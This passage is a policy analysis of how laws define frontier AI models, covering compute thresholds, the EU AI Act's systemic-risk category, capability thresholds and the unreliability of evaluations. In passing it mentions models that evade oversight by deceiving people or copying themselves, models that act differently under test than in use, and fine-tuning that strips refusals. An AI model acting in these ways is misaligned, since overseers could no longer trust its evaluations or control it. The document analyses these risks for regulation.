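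At that rate, the performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026, after four and a half halvings. The uncertainty is large, and the ends of the range give 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in the range, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take well under the legal threshold within three years. But predicting text is very different from designing a weapon, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same speed.

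Legislators therefore can't update the threshold sensibly until they decide whether it should cover frontier models or dangerous ones. To keep covering only the leading models, they would have to raise it about fourfold a year, from 10²⁶ in October 2023 to 6.4 × 10²⁷ in October 2026. To keep covering every model with a given level of ability, they would have to lower it over the same period from 10²⁶ to around 4 × 10²⁴, less than a thousandth of the other figure.

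The FRONTIER Act requires officials to set the training compute threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But it allows them only to raise the threshold. If better methods made models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, officials could not lower the threshold to cover them.

Distillation makes the problem worse, because the student model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to produce in the teacher. Maldonado groups it with other ways of making a smaller model, such as pruning, which removes some of the weights, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. The state laws probably handle pruning and quantization adequately. A pruned copy is a modification of an earlier model, so its compute total includes the original training run. A distilled student usually has its own weights and its own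 training run, and nothing in the California text clearly adds the teacher's compute to the student's. New York's original bill explicitly covered distillation, but the amendment removed that language.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and 50,000 tokens of working would take a hundred times as many operations. They often solve harder problems this way, without any change to their weights. A customer who pays for more computation can therefore get more capability from a model without changing its legal status.

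Maldonado offers no measurements of how much capability the threshold misses in these ways, and SB 53 addresses part of the criticism. The California law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which gives reasoning models much of their skill, but it can't account for how long someone later lets the model think.

### What happened to supercomputers

American export controls in the 1990s measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. Officials kept raising the limit as ordinary computers caught up, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 they replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

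Faster chips were one problem, and another was that a buyer could purchase several permitted computers and connect them to do the work of a forbidden one. The controls applied to individual machines and had no good way to deal with this.

Counting the total operations in a training run avoids the second weakness, since the total is the same whether the developer uses one data centre or five. It doesn't avoid the first, because both kinds of rule set a fixed number for something that grows exponentially. In one respect, the AI laws are less prepared for that growth. The executive branch could raise the supercomputer limit itself, but California's Department of Technology may only recommend a new definition each year from 2027, which the legislature then has to pass. An out-of-date supercomputer limit mostly hindered harmless sales, while an out-of-date compute threshold can also fail to cover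 dangerous models.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt the largest training runs. It calls compute an indirect proxy for risk and concedes that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It prefers compute thresholds to tests of dangerous capabilities because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. A compute threshold also takes effect before training, when it is still possible not to create the model.

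To keep the threshold from becoming outdated, they propose that experts revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability to calibrate it. When a new model matches an older one with less compute, the experts would lower the threshold by a similar amount. This would work for gradual improvements in training methods but less well for distillation, because a threshold low enough to catch every good student model would also catch many ordinary models.

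SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Few measures meet all three criteria as well as training compute. Parameter count and dataset size are also easy to state, but the Institute for Law and AI reports that compute is more closely correlated with performance and harder to manipulate. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that finer measures of hardware, such as how fast chips can exchange data, are too complicated to serve as a clear trigger.

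As a first filter, compute handles only one kind of error well, the inclusion of a harmless model. The developer loses some time on paperwork, and a closer look corrects the mistake. The harm is tolerable while the duties are light, but would be much greater if crossing the threshold meant a ban or a long delay. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets the closer look, so no later stage can correct the mistake. A law that uses compute as its only criterion therefore needs a second one for small models that turn out to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators be ready to replace the measure as well as the threshold value, which at least leaves room to add a second criterion.

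SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### The five test systems

The table shows whether each definition covers the model itself, leaving aside the revenue tests.

| System | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047, May 2024 version | RAISE Act as first passed | Current laws of California, New York and Illinois |
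|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leading model (5 × 10²⁶) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, distilled from A (10²⁴) | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| C, biological design (2 × 10²³) | Yes, if trained mainly on biological sequences | No | No | No |
| D, the leader of two years ago (3 × 10²⁵) | No | Unclear | No | No |
| E, the military copy of A (5 × 10²⁶) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even New York's clause for distilled models would not have covered B. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, B's 10²⁴ cost about $1 million, well under the clause's $5 million minimum. The early version of SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover B, because its test was how well a model would perform. But that test referred to the performance one could expect from the amount of compute, and a developer might argue that nobody expects much from 10²⁴ operations.

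The executive order covers C only because it has a separate threshold for biology. The state laws have dropped that threshold, and they wouldn't cover C even if its compute were a thousand times higher, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. C's exclusion reflects a choice about scope more than a flaw in compute as a measure, and a legislature worried about engineered pandemics could restore the 10²³ threshold by adding one sentence.

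D stays below the American threshold unless somebody trains it with another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what its original developer used. But a much smaller amount of fine-tuning might be enough to make it dangerous.

E counts as a frontier model everywhere A does, but the ministry that runs E has no duties under the state laws because it didn't train the model. New York's definition of a "person" in any case covers only non-governmental bodies.

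## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute is among the most advanced, but the developer can argue otherwise, and officials can add models below that threshold. The Act calls models in this category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

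### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

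Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by a comparison much like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. A model has them if its capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, as the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the article. "Recorded" may mean that only documented results set the standard, in which case a secret model wouldn't raise it.

Oddly, the two definitions together imply that a model less capable than the most advanced ones poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much harm it could do, because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission expects the required level of capability to change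 as models improve.

### How a model enters the category

A model must first count as general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech would meet the test, but the Commission would exclude it if it could do little else. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it tenfold in under three months, after deciding that some of the small models in its sample were non-commercial research projects that didn't represent what the Act should cover.

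The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the European threshold as sufficient but not necessary, whereas the temporary threshold in Biden's executive order was both sufficient and necessary. However, a developer can contest the presumption, so the European threshold is not strictly sufficient.

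*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run starts. They must report it to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how they calculated it.

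With this notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The argument is harder to make the further the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission considers the size of the excess. Safety measures don't support the argument, because in the Commission's view a model with a good content filter still poses the risk that the filter is meant to reduce. The duties end only when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument.

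The European Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for doing so. In Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Annex XIII*, the first three are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and access to tools. The number of users matters because the Act's idea of systemic risk includes influence on the market as well as danger. Under one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model can qualify through its reach instead of its capabilities. The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

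The category covers a model only if a company places it on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses, such as running a model in-house to provide an essential part of a service to customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before any release. A laboratory could therefore keep its most capable model for its own researchers without bringing it into the category.

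### Counting compute under the 2025 guidelines

The Commission asks developers to include all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer must count the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI model has written, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes examples the developer threw away, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other material online. This creates a loophole, since a company could publish its synthetic data and stop counting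 the computation behind it, though its competitors could then use the data too.

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model |
| Producing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Producing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
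| | Training separate models that score the main model's answers |
| | Failed experiments, if people learn from them but discard the results |

A developer that copies a model's weights must therefore count the compute used to produce them, but a developer that trains a new model to imitate the original doesn't have to count the original's compute. The practical reason may be that an outside company often can't find out how much compute was used to make the original. The guidelines don't give this reason, though, and the exclusion applies even when the developer made the original itself.

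### Models that another company modifies

Under the Commission's rough rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too.

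For the largest models, a third of the original training compute is a very large amount. A company that modifies System A, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, would have to use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to become the provider of the modified model. It could use 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model, without becoming the provider.

A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it must use a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For System A, this is one-fiftieth of the threshold based on its original compute. Whether the company becomes a provider can therefore depend on how much the original developer has disclosed, which is unrelated to how dangerous the modification is.

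The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission says few modifications currently meet it. The guidelines don't bind companies, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

No revised guidelines seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions a set dated 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has published further questions and answers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, they cover classification and modification, which companies say are still hard to interpret.

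### Four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act's definition of systemic risk is so broad that a developer might struggle to know what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, is more specific. Maldonado writes that it narrows systemic risk to four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over AI
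- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code affects only what developers do about a model after the Act covers it, so a company can't leave the category by showing that its model is bad at all four.

The Code does not replace the wider definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the Code's four risks as examples of large-scale harm and adds threats to fundamental rights. Before the Code was finished, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, cited Court of Justice rulings that legislators must settle the essential rules themselves rather than delegate them. Under that principle, a voluntary code can help companies set priorities but can't remove fundamental rights from the definition.

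### The category in practice

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It intends to keep trying these talks first and to use its formal powers when the talks fail. Those powers include demanding access to a model, ordering it off the market and fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

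The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some of the requests concerned model safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data.

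Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to be public as of early October 2026. There also seems to be no public count of notifications, and no confirmed public example of a company contesting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model, though all of these may have happened privately. The scientific panel, whose 60 experts can prompt a designation, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

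The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP hasn't changed. The first amendment to the Act, in July 2026, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Act empowers it to make. It has said it might adjust the threshold or add others, but it doesn't seem to have published a formal proposal to do either.

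In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, released six outside studies commissioned to explore alternatives to the current approach. The European Commission (2025) expects them to inform its work on the Act. One examines compute thresholds, another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and a third considers a model's reach. A fourth offers a framework for deciding whether a modified model is new based on changes in its behaviour. This would address the main weakness of the one-third rule, which can miss large changes in behaviour caused by a small amount of fine-tuning, but it would require someone to test both the original and the modified model.

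### Gains, and costs in predictability

The parts of the definition make up for each other's weaknesses. The compute threshold gives companies notice before they train a model. Developers can contest the classification to get harmless models removed from the category, and the Commission can designate dangerous models that used little compute. The developer, who knows the model best, has to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the category, while the Commission has to act to include one below it.

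Maldonado prefers the European comparison over a fixed number. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, to develop a similar definition based on capabilities. But the EU still has no official test for making the comparison. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts a delegated act, developers must notify the Commission only if they cross the 10²⁵ threshold or make a large modification to a covered model.

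Companies above the threshold can calculate their position in advance. A company below it faces more uncertainty, because the Act gives no weights for the seven criteria for designation and a developer cannot know before release how many users its model will attract. The Act softens the effect of a designation by starting the company's duties only when the Commission informs it.

Future changes to the threshold are also hard to predict. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep it in line with "the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Unlike officials under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the Commission may raise or lower the number. But like American legislators, it must choose whether the threshold should track the leading models or a fixed level of ability.

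### Countries without a shared regulator

A single country could copy the whole scheme within its borders if it had enough staff. The AI Office has more than 140 staff members, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A group of countries could easily copy the compute threshold, since each could apply the same calculation to its own companies. The other parts of the scheme depend on institutions that the 27 EU members share. The Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, and one court settles disputes about what the rules mean.

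Without a common regulator, each government would probably judge its own companies' attempts to contest the presumption, and it would have an incentive to accept weak arguments. Letting rivals judge them would be little better, because a convincing case may reveal a model's design, data and training methods. Designation would be even harder, because a government is unlikely to let a competitor decide that one of its models is dangerous on the basis of seven unweighted criteria. The EU also has leverage over foreign developers who want to sell to Europeans, but that leverage does not extend to a state that builds a model for its own use. Close allies might recognise each other's decisions, but rivals could probably agree only on the compute threshold and perhaps on exchanging notices.

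### The five test systems

| System | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A, the leading model | 50 times the threshold | Covered |
| B, distilled from A | One-tenth of it | Uncertain, but the Commission could designate it |
| C, biological design | One-fiftieth of it | Not covered, because it isn't general-purpose |
| D, the leader of two years ago | Three times the threshold | Presumed covered, but its developer may be able to contest this |
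| E, the military copy of A | 50 times the threshold | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |

Whether System B is in the category depends partly on who made it. If A's developer did, the Commission might regard B as a later version of A, and B would then be in the category because A is. The guidelines count everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw.

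If another company made B, B's compute total leaves out the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train A. The company must still count the compute used to generate private training examples for B with A, but this is unlikely to matter. If A has 405 billion parameters, generating each token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so A would have to generate about 11 trillion tokens to raise B's total from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That is around 70 percent of the size of Llama 3.1's training set.

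B could still qualify through its capabilities, because a model enters the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. B is slightly weaker than A, but the Commission asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, so a small gap might not exclude it. Its maker could then be subject to all the duties without having to notify anyone, and would have no official test for determining whether they applied. The Commission could remove the doubt by designating B if it learned what B could do, perhaps from the scientific panel or through the AI Office's channel for whistleblowers. None of the current American state laws gives officials a comparable power over a single model.

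C is not a general-purpose model, since it can't generate ordinary language and does little outside biology. The Commission may designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk, so it can't designate C.

Timing matters for D because its developer may contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. The challenge would fail for a newly released leading model. Article 52 allows designated models to be reassessed but has no equivalent for those that entered through the threshold, so D might have stayed in the category long after better models appeared. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. If D came out in late 2024 and its developer waited until the deadline, the Commission would compare it with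 models almost three years newer, and the challenge might succeed.

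## Definition by dangerous capability

A capability threshold covers an AI model once it can do a specified dangerous task well enough, or help a person do it. The task might be making a nerve agent or breaking into a power company's network. Compute and rank don't matter, so in principle the threshold covers small distilled models as well as large ones. It is also closer than compute or rank to the harm that legislators want to prevent. But "can do" has several meanings, and a model may meet the threshold under one but not another.

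### Four things to measure

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 programs with known security flaws to test how well a model can attack computers. These invented results show four quantities that legal texts tend not to distinguish.

| Quantity | What the laboratory measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Programs that a skilled tester can get the model to break into with its safeguards off | 40 of 100 |
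| Propensity | How often the model attacks a computer during an ordinary task, unasked | 1 run in 500 |
| Safeguarded capability | Programs that the same tester can get the public version to break into | 3 of 100 |
| Uplift | The gain over existing tools, with which the tester breaks into 35 | 5 more |

A law with a threshold of 30 programs would cover this model if the threshold applied to capability, but not if it applied to capability with safeguards in place or to uplift.

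The right choice depends partly on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the safeguards on. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so capability is the better guide. Propensity matters most for models that act with little supervision, because they could do harm without anyone misusing them.

Uplift comes closest to measuring the danger a model adds, but it needs a baseline. Suppose novices with a search engine have a 5 percent chance of making some pathogen, and each new model adds three percentage points. If the law compares each model with everything already available, including the previous model, no model reaches a five-point threshold, even though the chance of success rises to 17 percent after four models. Legislators could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. But the law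 would then cover every later model that passed the threshold, including those that add nothing to what people can already download.

### The three capabilities in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". The order's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Code of Federal Regulations, required high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

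- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The weapons example describes uplift, because lowering a barrier means making a task easier than it already was. It covers only non-experts, so it wouldn't include a model that helped trained virologists make a more dangerous weapon than they could alone. However, the words "such as" before the list allowed for other dangers. The cyber example describes capability, without comparing the model to the automated tools that hackers already have.

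The example about evading control is the hardest to apply. It could mean a model that deceives its own operators, or one that helps a person hide something from the authorities. It is also unclear whether a model qualifies if it can deceive but does not tend to.

The order was clearer about safeguards. A model met the definition even if its developer had added protections against misuse. It also met the definition if someone could "easily" modify it to perform the dangerous tasks. In a 2023 note for CNAS, an American think tank, Paul Scharre wrote that a model might cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but a few hundred dollars of further training could remove its refusals. Testing whether a model can be easily modified means trying to modify it. The result depends on how hard the testers try, and the order set no budget for the attempt.

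It also weakened its capability test by requiring "at least tens of billions of parameters". Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, as much as System B. The definition would still exclude that model for its size, however well it performed.

### What ministers agreed in Seoul

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries listed include the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, Brazil or Ireland, which had all joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The EU signed as a bloc for its members, including Ireland. No reasons for the absences are listed. China's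 absence matters most, because its companies are the main competitors of American companies.

The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement is more precise than Biden's order on this point because it lists propensity separately from capability. Its examples do not include nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

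The term "non-state actors" excludes governments that use a model in their own weapons programmes. This exclusion probably made agreement easier, since no government had to discuss its own laboratories. But the ministers also reaffirmed the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which bind states.

The statement calls for thresholds for risks that would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", so testers should disregard safeguards when deciding whether a model crosses one. But its next sentence lists safeguards among the possible criteria for assessing risk, along with capabilities, propensities, likely misuse, the system around the model and the model's reach. The criteria are unweighted, so two governments could apply them all honestly to the same model and disagree.

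Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported a commitment to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers themselves used softer wording. They planned to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. That summit, held in February 2025, does not seem to have produced an agreed set of thresholds.

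### A classified threshold

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only cyber risks. It directs agencies to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself contains no definition. A model that could design a pandemic virus but couldn't hack would presumably not qualify.

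Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licence requirement. In practice, companies may feel less free to decline. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that while officials were drafting the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

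The same order also treats covered frontier models as useful for defense. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, because a model that finds security flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them.

Officials finished the framework in August. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not tell. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting applies only to top-tier American products and exempts cheaper ones. If the report is correct, officials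 have added a comparison with the best models and a nationality test to the capability threshold, so a cheap or foreign model that hacks just as well would not be vetted.

One argument for secrecy is that a developer who knows the test can train a model to do badly on it. Another comes from Semafor's columnist, who thinks the main benefit is an early look at new cyber capabilities, which a government would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy replies that AI rules should follow export controls, which have for decades published their thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

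Her comparison is limited because anyone can check a key's length from the product, whereas a hacking score means something only in relation to a particular test. If officials published "70 percent" but kept the test secret, a developer would learn almost nothing, so they would have to describe at least the kinds of task involved.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is a little less definite, because it lets the director choose the threshold but has "the Federal Government" decide about individual models. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while officials keep the final decision. These assessors might well catch mistakes, but even a flawless threshold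 is no use in a treaty if it is classified, since the other parties couldn't know what they were agreeing to.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have written the most detailed capability thresholds in public use. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model's cyber capability "High" if the model removed existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The rating was "Critical" if, among other things, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The High threshold therefore depends partly on uplift to attackers, while the Critical threshold depends on what the model itself can do.

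OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and called this a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. So the Critical label applies to the model without its safeguards and doesn't by itself prevent release.

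A statute based on the wording of these announcements would have to choose whether to cover models that have a dangerous capability or models that can't be shown to lack one. The less is known about a model, the more these two standards differ.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns helping people, who may be experts, make novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. These conclusions are compatible because a model can provide significant help without helping anyone make a novel weapon. However, a more cautious evaluator could conclude from the same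 evidence that the model had crossed CB-2.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of vagueness throughout the industry. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their safety standards together.

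These marks are harsh for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues partly concede, and they grade what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the vagueness has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The company with the loosest threshold is therefore the least likely to be fined.

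### One model, several results

A legal threshold works only if competent testers get roughly the same answer when they test the same model. Recent measurements suggest that they often wouldn't.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, although it has nothing to do with weapons. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and people can solve every game. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness.

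A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness was the same for every developer's model, while the Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to Astra during a long task. A law with a threshold of 80 percent would have covered Astra under only one of the two harnesses.

The foundation prefers the lower figure for comparing companies' models. The higher figure is more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker will use the best software available. Someone may also build a better harness soon after a test, so the test can show a model's minimum capability but can't easily show its maximum.

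METR's time horizons have a different weakness. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. To locate h well, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Once a model completes nearly everything in the set, a few ambiguous results on the longest tasks can move h a long way. METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, it gave three time horizons instead of one and cautioned that they weren't robust. A regulator with a threshold somewhere between them would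 have had no good way to choose.

The 50 percent mark is also a convention. A bank needs software that works almost every time, but a hacker can often try again. A hacker with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Uplift is even harder to measure, because it requires experiments with human participants. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

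Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices as capable as virologists, but it doesn't rule out modest help, and it can't show what 2026 models do.

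A bigger trial would help, but researchers would need roughly 630 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. By the time they had recruited and supervised that many people, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

Models may also behave differently in a test from how they behave in use, which could distort any of these results.

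### Agreed tests and shared evaluators

Some of this disagreement is avoidable. If a treaty had specified the harness, Astra would have had one score. A full protocol would also set the number of attempts, the required success rate, the computing budget and, for uplift studies, who the novices are and what else they may use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common measurement standards at the United Nations in September 2026. The Seoul ministers had already planned for their national AI safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and write joint testing guidelines.

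A protocol makes results repeatable, which is very useful in a dispute, but the results can still be wrong. Every laboratory could agree that a model scores 62.7 percent while an attacker with better software gets 99.9 percent from it. The parties would have to keep updating the protocol and keep the questions from developers, who might train models on them. They would also want to keep biology questions secret from everyone else.

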